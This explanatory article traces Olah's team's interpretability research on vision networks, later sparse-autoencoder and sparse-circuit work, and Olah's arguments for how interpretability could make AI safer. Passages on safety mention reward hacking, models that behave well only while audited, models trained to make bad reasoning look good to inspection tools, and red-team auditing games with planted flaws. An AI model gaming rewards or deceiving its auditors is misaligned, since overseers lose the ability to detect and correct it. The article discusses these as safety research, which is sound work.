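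When an earlier and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore fires when small curves line up along a larger one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern rotates from one member of the family to the next, a symmetry that the team called equivariance. The grid simplifies the real connection, because the team multiplied the weights together and ignored an intermediate step that sets negative values to zero.

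A more complex circuit in InceptionV1 recognizes dogs' heads. It has separate pathways, spanning several layers, for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The team had expected something cruder, such as a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah reported in his talk that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as expected if the circuit works this way.

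The most demanding check was to rebuild a circuit. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors, and Cammarata expanded it for publication. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the result with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that the rebuilt neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm the team had read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves. The trained neurons may also do other things, since they have many additional small weights whose role the team did not understand.

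### Cars hidden among dogs

A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car detector. The team called this superposition. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, the team concluded that such mixtures are not just a failure to separate the two.

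Superposition can save neurons. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. Suppose that the car and dog features have directions c and d, each of length 1, and strengths C and D. The layer's activations are then Cc + Dd, and a later neuron that measures the car direction gets

C + D(c·d)

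The second term is interference from the dog. It is small if the directions are nearly perpendicular. In a layer of 500 neurons, c·d for two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the interference seldom matters, and later layers can still detect which one is present.

Neurons that take part in several features make a network's weights hard to interpret. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and one example is mixed4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, and its effect on the other 24 pairs might be accidental, but nobody can tell this from the weight alone. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. They hoped either to "unfold"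 a trained network into pure features or to train networks that do not mix them, and later researchers have tried both.

### How much of the network they understood

In his 2020 talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. Early vision is the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. If coverage refers to the share of neurons, the team understood about 850 of these and roughly a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. The team judged for itself which neurons it understood, and its standard varied. It wrote a whole article about some early neurons and inspected others for a few minutes. Olah also said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to finish.

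The evidence for universality was much weaker, and the team called it anecdotal. It had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and some low-level features in models trained on photographs of places rather than objects. A proper test would identify features in many models, show that they are the same and not merely correlated, and check that the same weights connect them. "Zoom In" argues that if universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models separately and start again whenever those changed.

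### Microscope and multimodal neurons

In April 2020 the team released OpenAI Microscope, a public website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in several well-known vision models. The announcement gives the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another. Schubert, Petrov and Carter were the main contributors. The website is unrelated to "microscope AI", a safety idea that the next section covers.

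Each neuron on the site had its own web address. A researcher who claimed that a car detector combined a wheel detector and a window detector could link to all three, and readers could check the claim in seconds. The links also identified the exact network, which was useful because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Making the images for a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so the site particularly helped people without much computing power. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques. Its announcement is still online, but it is unclear whether the company still maintains the site.

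The team's last well-known result appeared in Distill in March 2021, after Olah had left. Goh, Olah and others found neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. The finding suggested that the team's approach could reach more abstract features than curves and dogs' heads. Amodei compares these neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons that neuroscientists have reported in human brains, each of which responds to one particular person.

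### The sceptics' case

Many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful features, or that such features matter much. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others showed that networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than shape, and often classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Ari Morcos and others reported that deleting easily interpreted neurons hurt performance no more than deleting ones that were hard to interpret. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", which researchers debated in Distill in 2019, argued that networks also use patterns people cannot see.

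The curve studies in the Circuits work are strong evidence that networks detect more than texture, and the dog circuit shows sensitivity to how parts are arranged. But a network can contain shape detectors and still rely mostly on texture when it classifies a photograph. To show how much a feature matters, researchers have to remove it and measure how the network's output changes, as the team did for right-facing heads.

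A commenter on "Zoom In" objected that very deep residual networks seem to work differently. Each layer adds a small change to a running total, which looks more like gradually adjusting the data than like assembling a car from its parts. The team had found curve detectors in a residual network, but those are simple features, so finding them reveals little about the later layers. Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, and he did not know why.

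He also listed scale as an open problem, since the team had spent thousands of hours on a small network. In the study of nine vision models described earlier, Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models were no easier to interpret. There had been some reason to hope they would be, because if networks use superposition for lack of neurons, a larger one might be able to give each feature its own neuron. People's scores also fell sharply on every model when the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with more ordinary ones, so even a neuron whose strongest responses have an obvious meaning can be hard to predict on most images.

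### Returning to InceptionV1

Several years later, researchers found a way to attempt the "unfolding" that the team had hoped for. The sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + sum over i of fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. Amodei recalls that Anthropic adopted the method after finding that most neurons in language models were incoherent mixtures.

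Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the five early layers that Olah's team had studied. "Zoom In" describes the curve detectors as covering all 360 degrees, but the team's follow-up found gaps where no neuron matched the orientation. The autoencoder found curve features in several of these gaps, each spread over several neurons. It also split a neuron that responded to two opposite curves into one feature for each curve, plus a leftover feature that responded to both. The leftover feature shrank as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, which suggests it was an artifact of the autoencoder.

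These results support the claim that features correspond to directions, and they fit the team's explanation of polysemantic neurons. They also show why counting neurons is a poor measure of progress, since someone could understand every curve neuron in the layer and still miss some of its curve detectors. However, Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers selected examples, not a systematic survey. In later experiments in the same paper, many features spread across parallel branches of a layer, which the original analysis had treated separately. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples that spread across layers too, and concludes that the network as a whole still needs much more study.

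### High-low frequency detectors in mice

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, broad patterns on the other. They probably help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The team had not expected them, and some neuroscientists told Olah and his colleagues that animals might have them too. "Zoom In" proposed that such features could be used to test universality. If biologists found a feature in the brain after it was first discovered in artificial networks, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

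Ding, Tran and colleagues came close to running that test in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to synthesize 20 images for each neuron that should all excite it but differed from one another as much as possible, much like the diverse feature visualizations of 2017. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image.

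Many of the neurons had a field of view with two parts. One part responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

This is the best evidence so far that the hypothesis extends to brains, but it is not a confirmed prediction. The researchers were looking for any tolerance to change, not for this feature, and the original definition doesn't include tolerance to shifts. They also tested the neurons' preference for object boundaries on their model, not on the mice. One of them, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team before "Zoom In", so the two groups did not make the comparison entirely independently.

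### OpenAI's sparse circuits

In November 2025, OpenAI returned to the team's other hope, training networks that do not mix their features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. None of these researchers had been on the Clarity team, though they thank Goh and Olah for discussions. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 weights nonzero in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in a sparse model has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. This makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

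To measure the benefit, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could for each of 20 simple tasks while keeping the model able to do the task. They removed a part by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

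One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that should end a string of text. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has only nine connections.

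Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. "Zoom In" had asked for falsifiable predictions of this kind.

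*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. One would expect this if sparsity reduces the problem of 25 meanings per connection.

Even in sparse models, the more complex circuits still spread some concepts over several neurons that also do other things. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they explained in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect them to match the most capable systems. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and using the circuits found there as a guide to larger ordinary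 models. That plan depends on both kinds of model learning similar circuits, and the evidence for this is still preliminary, as it was for universality in 2020.

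## How Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer

In June 2016, a year after DeepDream, Olah and Dario Amodei were joint first authors of a paper on accidents in machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Public discussion of such accidents often centred on superintelligent machines. Olah and his coauthors thought this led to imprecise speculation, so they described five problems that researchers could already study by experiment. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office:

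- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can then clean faster.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for finding no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

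*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions transparency in a single line, in a list of related problems that includes privacy, fairness and security, rather than among its five main problems. According to the paper, systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, while systems that control things directly can cause harm that people may be unable to correct. Olah's later idea of microscope AI relies on the same contrast. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the original definitions miss.

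Olah's reasons for thinking interpretability could help with safety went mostly unrecorded until November 2019, when Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In a comment, Olah called it "pretty accurate" and credited much of the thinking to colleagues at Clarity and a wider group around Distill, not all of whom shared his views on safety. The post describes four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on a model's reasoning, and microscope AI.

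### Auditing

A developer who inspects a trained model may find that it has learned a proxy, something that accompanied the intended goal during training but may not accompany it later. A harmless example is a vision network that treated noodles as evidence of a wok. If the proxy is dangerous, the developer can discard the model and train another. Olah wanted audits throughout development, not just before release.

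The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example by making it classify images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher gets only the altered network and must work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools without looking at the network's errors. Ordinary testing would reveal this flaw only if someone happened to include a picture of a dog with a cat. Hubinger explains that the team wanted methods that would find such problems without researchers having to "get lucky".

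The game is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows the network has been altered, and the network does nothing to hide the change. Hubinger limits the argument to AI that isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan asked how well the auditors had done since it was published.

### Deliberate design and feedback on reasoning

Olah hoped that researchers would improve models by understanding them, which would also help safety because they would learn more about how the models fail. He also expected attitudes to change, since researchers who got used to understanding part of a model might become alarmed by the parts they didn't understand. Similarly, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would worry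 about a bridge that hadn't been analysed.

Interpretability could also change training itself. Developers usually judge a model's output, but with good tools they could also judge how the model reached it, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. Training would then minimize something like

error in the output + λ × (penalty for bad reasoning, as seen through the tools)

where λ sets how much the reasoning counts. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" had proposed this kind of feedback in 2018, with a warning that the model might end up fooling its developers. Training can lower the penalty by improving the reasoning or by making bad reasoning look good through the tools, and the formula rewards both equally. A later audit with the same tools would then be less informative, because training would already have favoured models that pass it.

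The team was also working on model diffing, a systematic way to compare models and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger suggested comparing successive versions of a model so that an overseer could follow what changes during training. Researchers have since built tools that compare features between models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that better tools could help developers find out why further training of an existing model (fine-tuning) has had unwanted effects.

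### Microscope AI

Auditing, design and feedback are meant to make a model safer to use. With microscope AI, people would train a model to predict a large body of data, but instead of using its output, they would look inside it to find out what it had learned about the world. They would then act on that knowledge themselves or through some automated process.

In Olah's example, someone who types a sentence into Google Translate and reads the translation is using it as an oracle, a system that answers questions. A microscope would let its user see the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate, which might include patterns that no linguist has described. An agent, such as the cleaning robot, takes actions in the world.

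Nick Cammarata coined the term, and Olah said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. In an earlier essay, "Visualizing Representations", Olah had compared a neural network to a telescope. An astronomer can learn about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but can learn more remarkable things about the stars. He thought that anyone who understood a model must also understand the data it works on.

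Olah felt that people in AI safety had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents. But he mostly agreed with the writer Gwern, who argued in an essay that agents would outcompete systems that only provide information. He thought microscopes were therefore unlikely to be competitive, and was mostly betting on the other three routes. He still had some hope that the machine learning community would turn away from agents, and was trying to encourage this through Distill. Hubinger's post adds that a coalition with a long lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for some time and use that time to learn how to make agents safe.

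Commenters disagreed about whether training a microscope would be safe. Ofer asked whether the proposal assumed that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was more dangerous than learning from fixed data. Olah said yes, because agents trained that way raise a much wider range of accident concerns. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs an incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope only has to build an internal model for people to read. Ofer replied that a microscope also needs training, for example to predict the next word of a text, and that this too is an incentive to give good answers. On this view, a model becomes a microscope only through how people use it after training, so they still need a safe way to train it.

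Steven Byrnes thought it was crucial that the system not model the consequences of its own outputs, since it then could not manipulate anyone. He did not know whether any training method could guarantee this. He half-joked about training the model in an underground bunker, cutting the power and digging up the computer to inspect it, but even then a hostile system might have left traps on the hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested telling the model almost nothing about our universe. Byrnes answered that this might be safer, but such a model could never explain what causes Alzheimer's disease. Ofer's objection is serious for very capable models but matters much less for the narrow scientific models that researchers have actually used as microscopes.

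### How interpretable could powerful models be?

All four routes depend on people being able to understand advanced models. Olah thought that interpretability would fall, rise and fall again as models became stronger:

| Strength of model | Ease of understanding | Olah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as linear regression | High | Each coefficient has a plain meaning |
| Weak neural networks | Low | They lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they use confused ones |
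| Stronger networks, up to about human level | Rising | They have room for crisp concepts like those people use |
| Beyond human level | Falling | Their concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien |

His evidence for the rise was that he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. *Why AI risk might be solved*, a newsletter from January 2020, makes a similar prediction, reached independently. Asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He expected it to have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped people could learn them with effort.

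The tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, described earlier, do not support the rising part of the curve. But they examined individual units, so a stronger model could still have crisp concepts spread over many neurons. Filan objected that even human-like concepts may be hard to recover. People easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the brain's wiring.

Olah compared fully understanding a neural network to decompiling a program, which turns its machine code back into code that people can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be readable and faithful to the network. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he imagined someone in 2012 finding an unknown program online that could do what these networks do, and said that everybody would rush to reverse engineer it.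 He was confident because, in the circuits work, neurons seemed meaningful enough that people could inspect every one with enough effort.

Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, since a network works with continuous numbers and ordinary code is discrete. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original without losing any final accuracy. Researchers could round weights or delete ones that made no difference, but they would not accept an approximation. Goh added that people already understand numerical algorithms, including some used in computer vision.

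This standard is hard to meet, and the team's hand-built curve detectors only approximated the trained ones. The standard may still be too weak for safety, because two networks can be equally accurate on a test set but behave differently on a rare, important input. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers have converted some simple trained networks into readable programs. Nobody knows how much of a large network can be converted this way, or how long the code would be.

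### Security and faster AI progress

Ben Pace doubted that a little more transparency would make a system a little more secure. Programmers find it very hard to secure a codebase that wasn't designed with security in mind, even when they can read it. Hubinger did not reply to this directly, but told another commenter that safety is relative and that transparency should make a system more likely to be safe, though it was unclear by how much. That is a reasonable defence of auditing as one check among several, but it doesn't address Pace's concern about an adversary, who needs to find only one weakness.

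Hubinger accepts in his post that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress. Olah bet that it would do this harm only if it also brought a larger benefit. If researchers who understand their models can beat automated trial and error, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move towards deliberate design. If they can't, progress will speed up only a little, and audits will still be useful. The commenter Raemon worried that partial understanding might be enough to build AGI but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger thought opaque methods could probably produce AGI anyway, since evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search.

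Olah did not think interpretability had begun to make AI more capable. In principle it could help a great deal, because a typical experiment shows only whether the error went up or down, while researchers could learn much more by studying the inside of the model. His team had noticed that InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. But Olah had interviewed researchers at leading groups, and nearly all of them said they would care about interpretability if it helped them improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do this, which is also when it would begin to make AI more capable.

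### The 2023 critique and audits of language models

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that other methods would probably do better at nearly everything people wanted from interpretability. A company that found deception in a language model, for example, would most likely have found it by prompting the model. Charbel-Raphaël also argued that listing a model's features would not settle whether it was safe, since a feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognize guns. He quoted Hubinger's own warning that a deceptive model might behave well while someone is watching and seize an opportunity later, without planning anything at the time auditors look.

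Richard Ngo replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that designing safe AI requires knowing what happens inside networks. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a critique this broad must show that, in the vast majority of plausible futures, interpretability would not noticeably improve safety. Both replies weaken the case for abandoning the research, but neither gives an example of interpretability outperforming a simpler method.

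Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the post claim by claim. He now thought it was a little too strong to call audits for deception "out of reach", although the first major ones had relied on prompts and behaviour. He also thought that public interpretability research had not significantly boosted capabilities, so the warning that it would be dangerous had probably been wrong and Olah's bet had held up so far on that point.

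Anthropic has since played a version of the auditing game with a language model. As Amodei described it in April 2025, a red team deliberately gave the model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. A language model is a much harder target than an image classifier, but the original game allowed only interpretability tools, and Amodei does not say how the teams would have done without them. Anthropic wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

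*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reported in 2025 that interpretability had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer. Developers still trained, tested and monitored these systems mostly by other means. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging the research by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field. Some researchers now want to replace the goal of fully reverse engineering models with work that measurably improves safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this change.

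### Scientific discoveries from inside models

Microscope AI has done better than Olah's low expectations suggested, although for several years there was little sign of it. In the review mentioned earlier, Filan pointed out that Go programs had changed how people play, but only through their moves and win estimates. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from studying the programs' internals. Charbel-Raphaël made the same objection in 2023, citing a study of the chess program AlphaZero that had looked only for concepts people already knew.

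Later that year, Schut and others extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. Charbel-Raphaël accepted this as an exception, but noted that AlphaZero is an agent, not a pure microscope, and expected future AI systems to teach people such concepts directly. If they do, microscope AI will lose much of its practical advantage, but people will have to trust what the AI tells them, which microscope AI was meant to avoid.

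The 2025 open-problems review uses Olah's term and adds examples from other fields. Researchers had studied one image network to learn how defendants' faces affect judges' decisions, and another to find previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins immune cells produce. Most scientists still could not do this work because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

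One result concerns Alzheimer's, the disease that Byrnes had mentioned. Pleiades, a model made by the company Prima Mente, can detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to the trade publication GEN, it has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens (small units of data). *Interpretability for Alzheimer's Detection* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked inside the model and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. Given one person with the disease and one without, the simpler model would give the person with the disease the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

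Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the simple classifier also worked on an independent group of people. It calls the discovery the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), but this is Goodfire's assessment of its own work, and the robustness study was only a pilot. The discovery is a possible sign of Alzheimer's, whereas Byrnes had hoped a microscope might reveal the cause.

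Other groups have tried to extract different kinds of knowledge. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports a competitive algorithm, extracted from a model of single cells, that covers how the body forms blood cells. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find features in models of clinical data and automatically match them to medical concepts.

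*From Observation to Insight* (2026) finds the overall record mixed and objects that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*". This contradicts Olah's claim that understanding a model has to imply understanding its data. A model can predict well from an accidental pattern, as the wok detector did with noodles, so a feature found in it is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new data, as Goodfire did with fragment lengths. Testing the discovery method is harder because there are no known answers to compare new discoveries with. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore checks whether its method can rediscover traits scientists already know.
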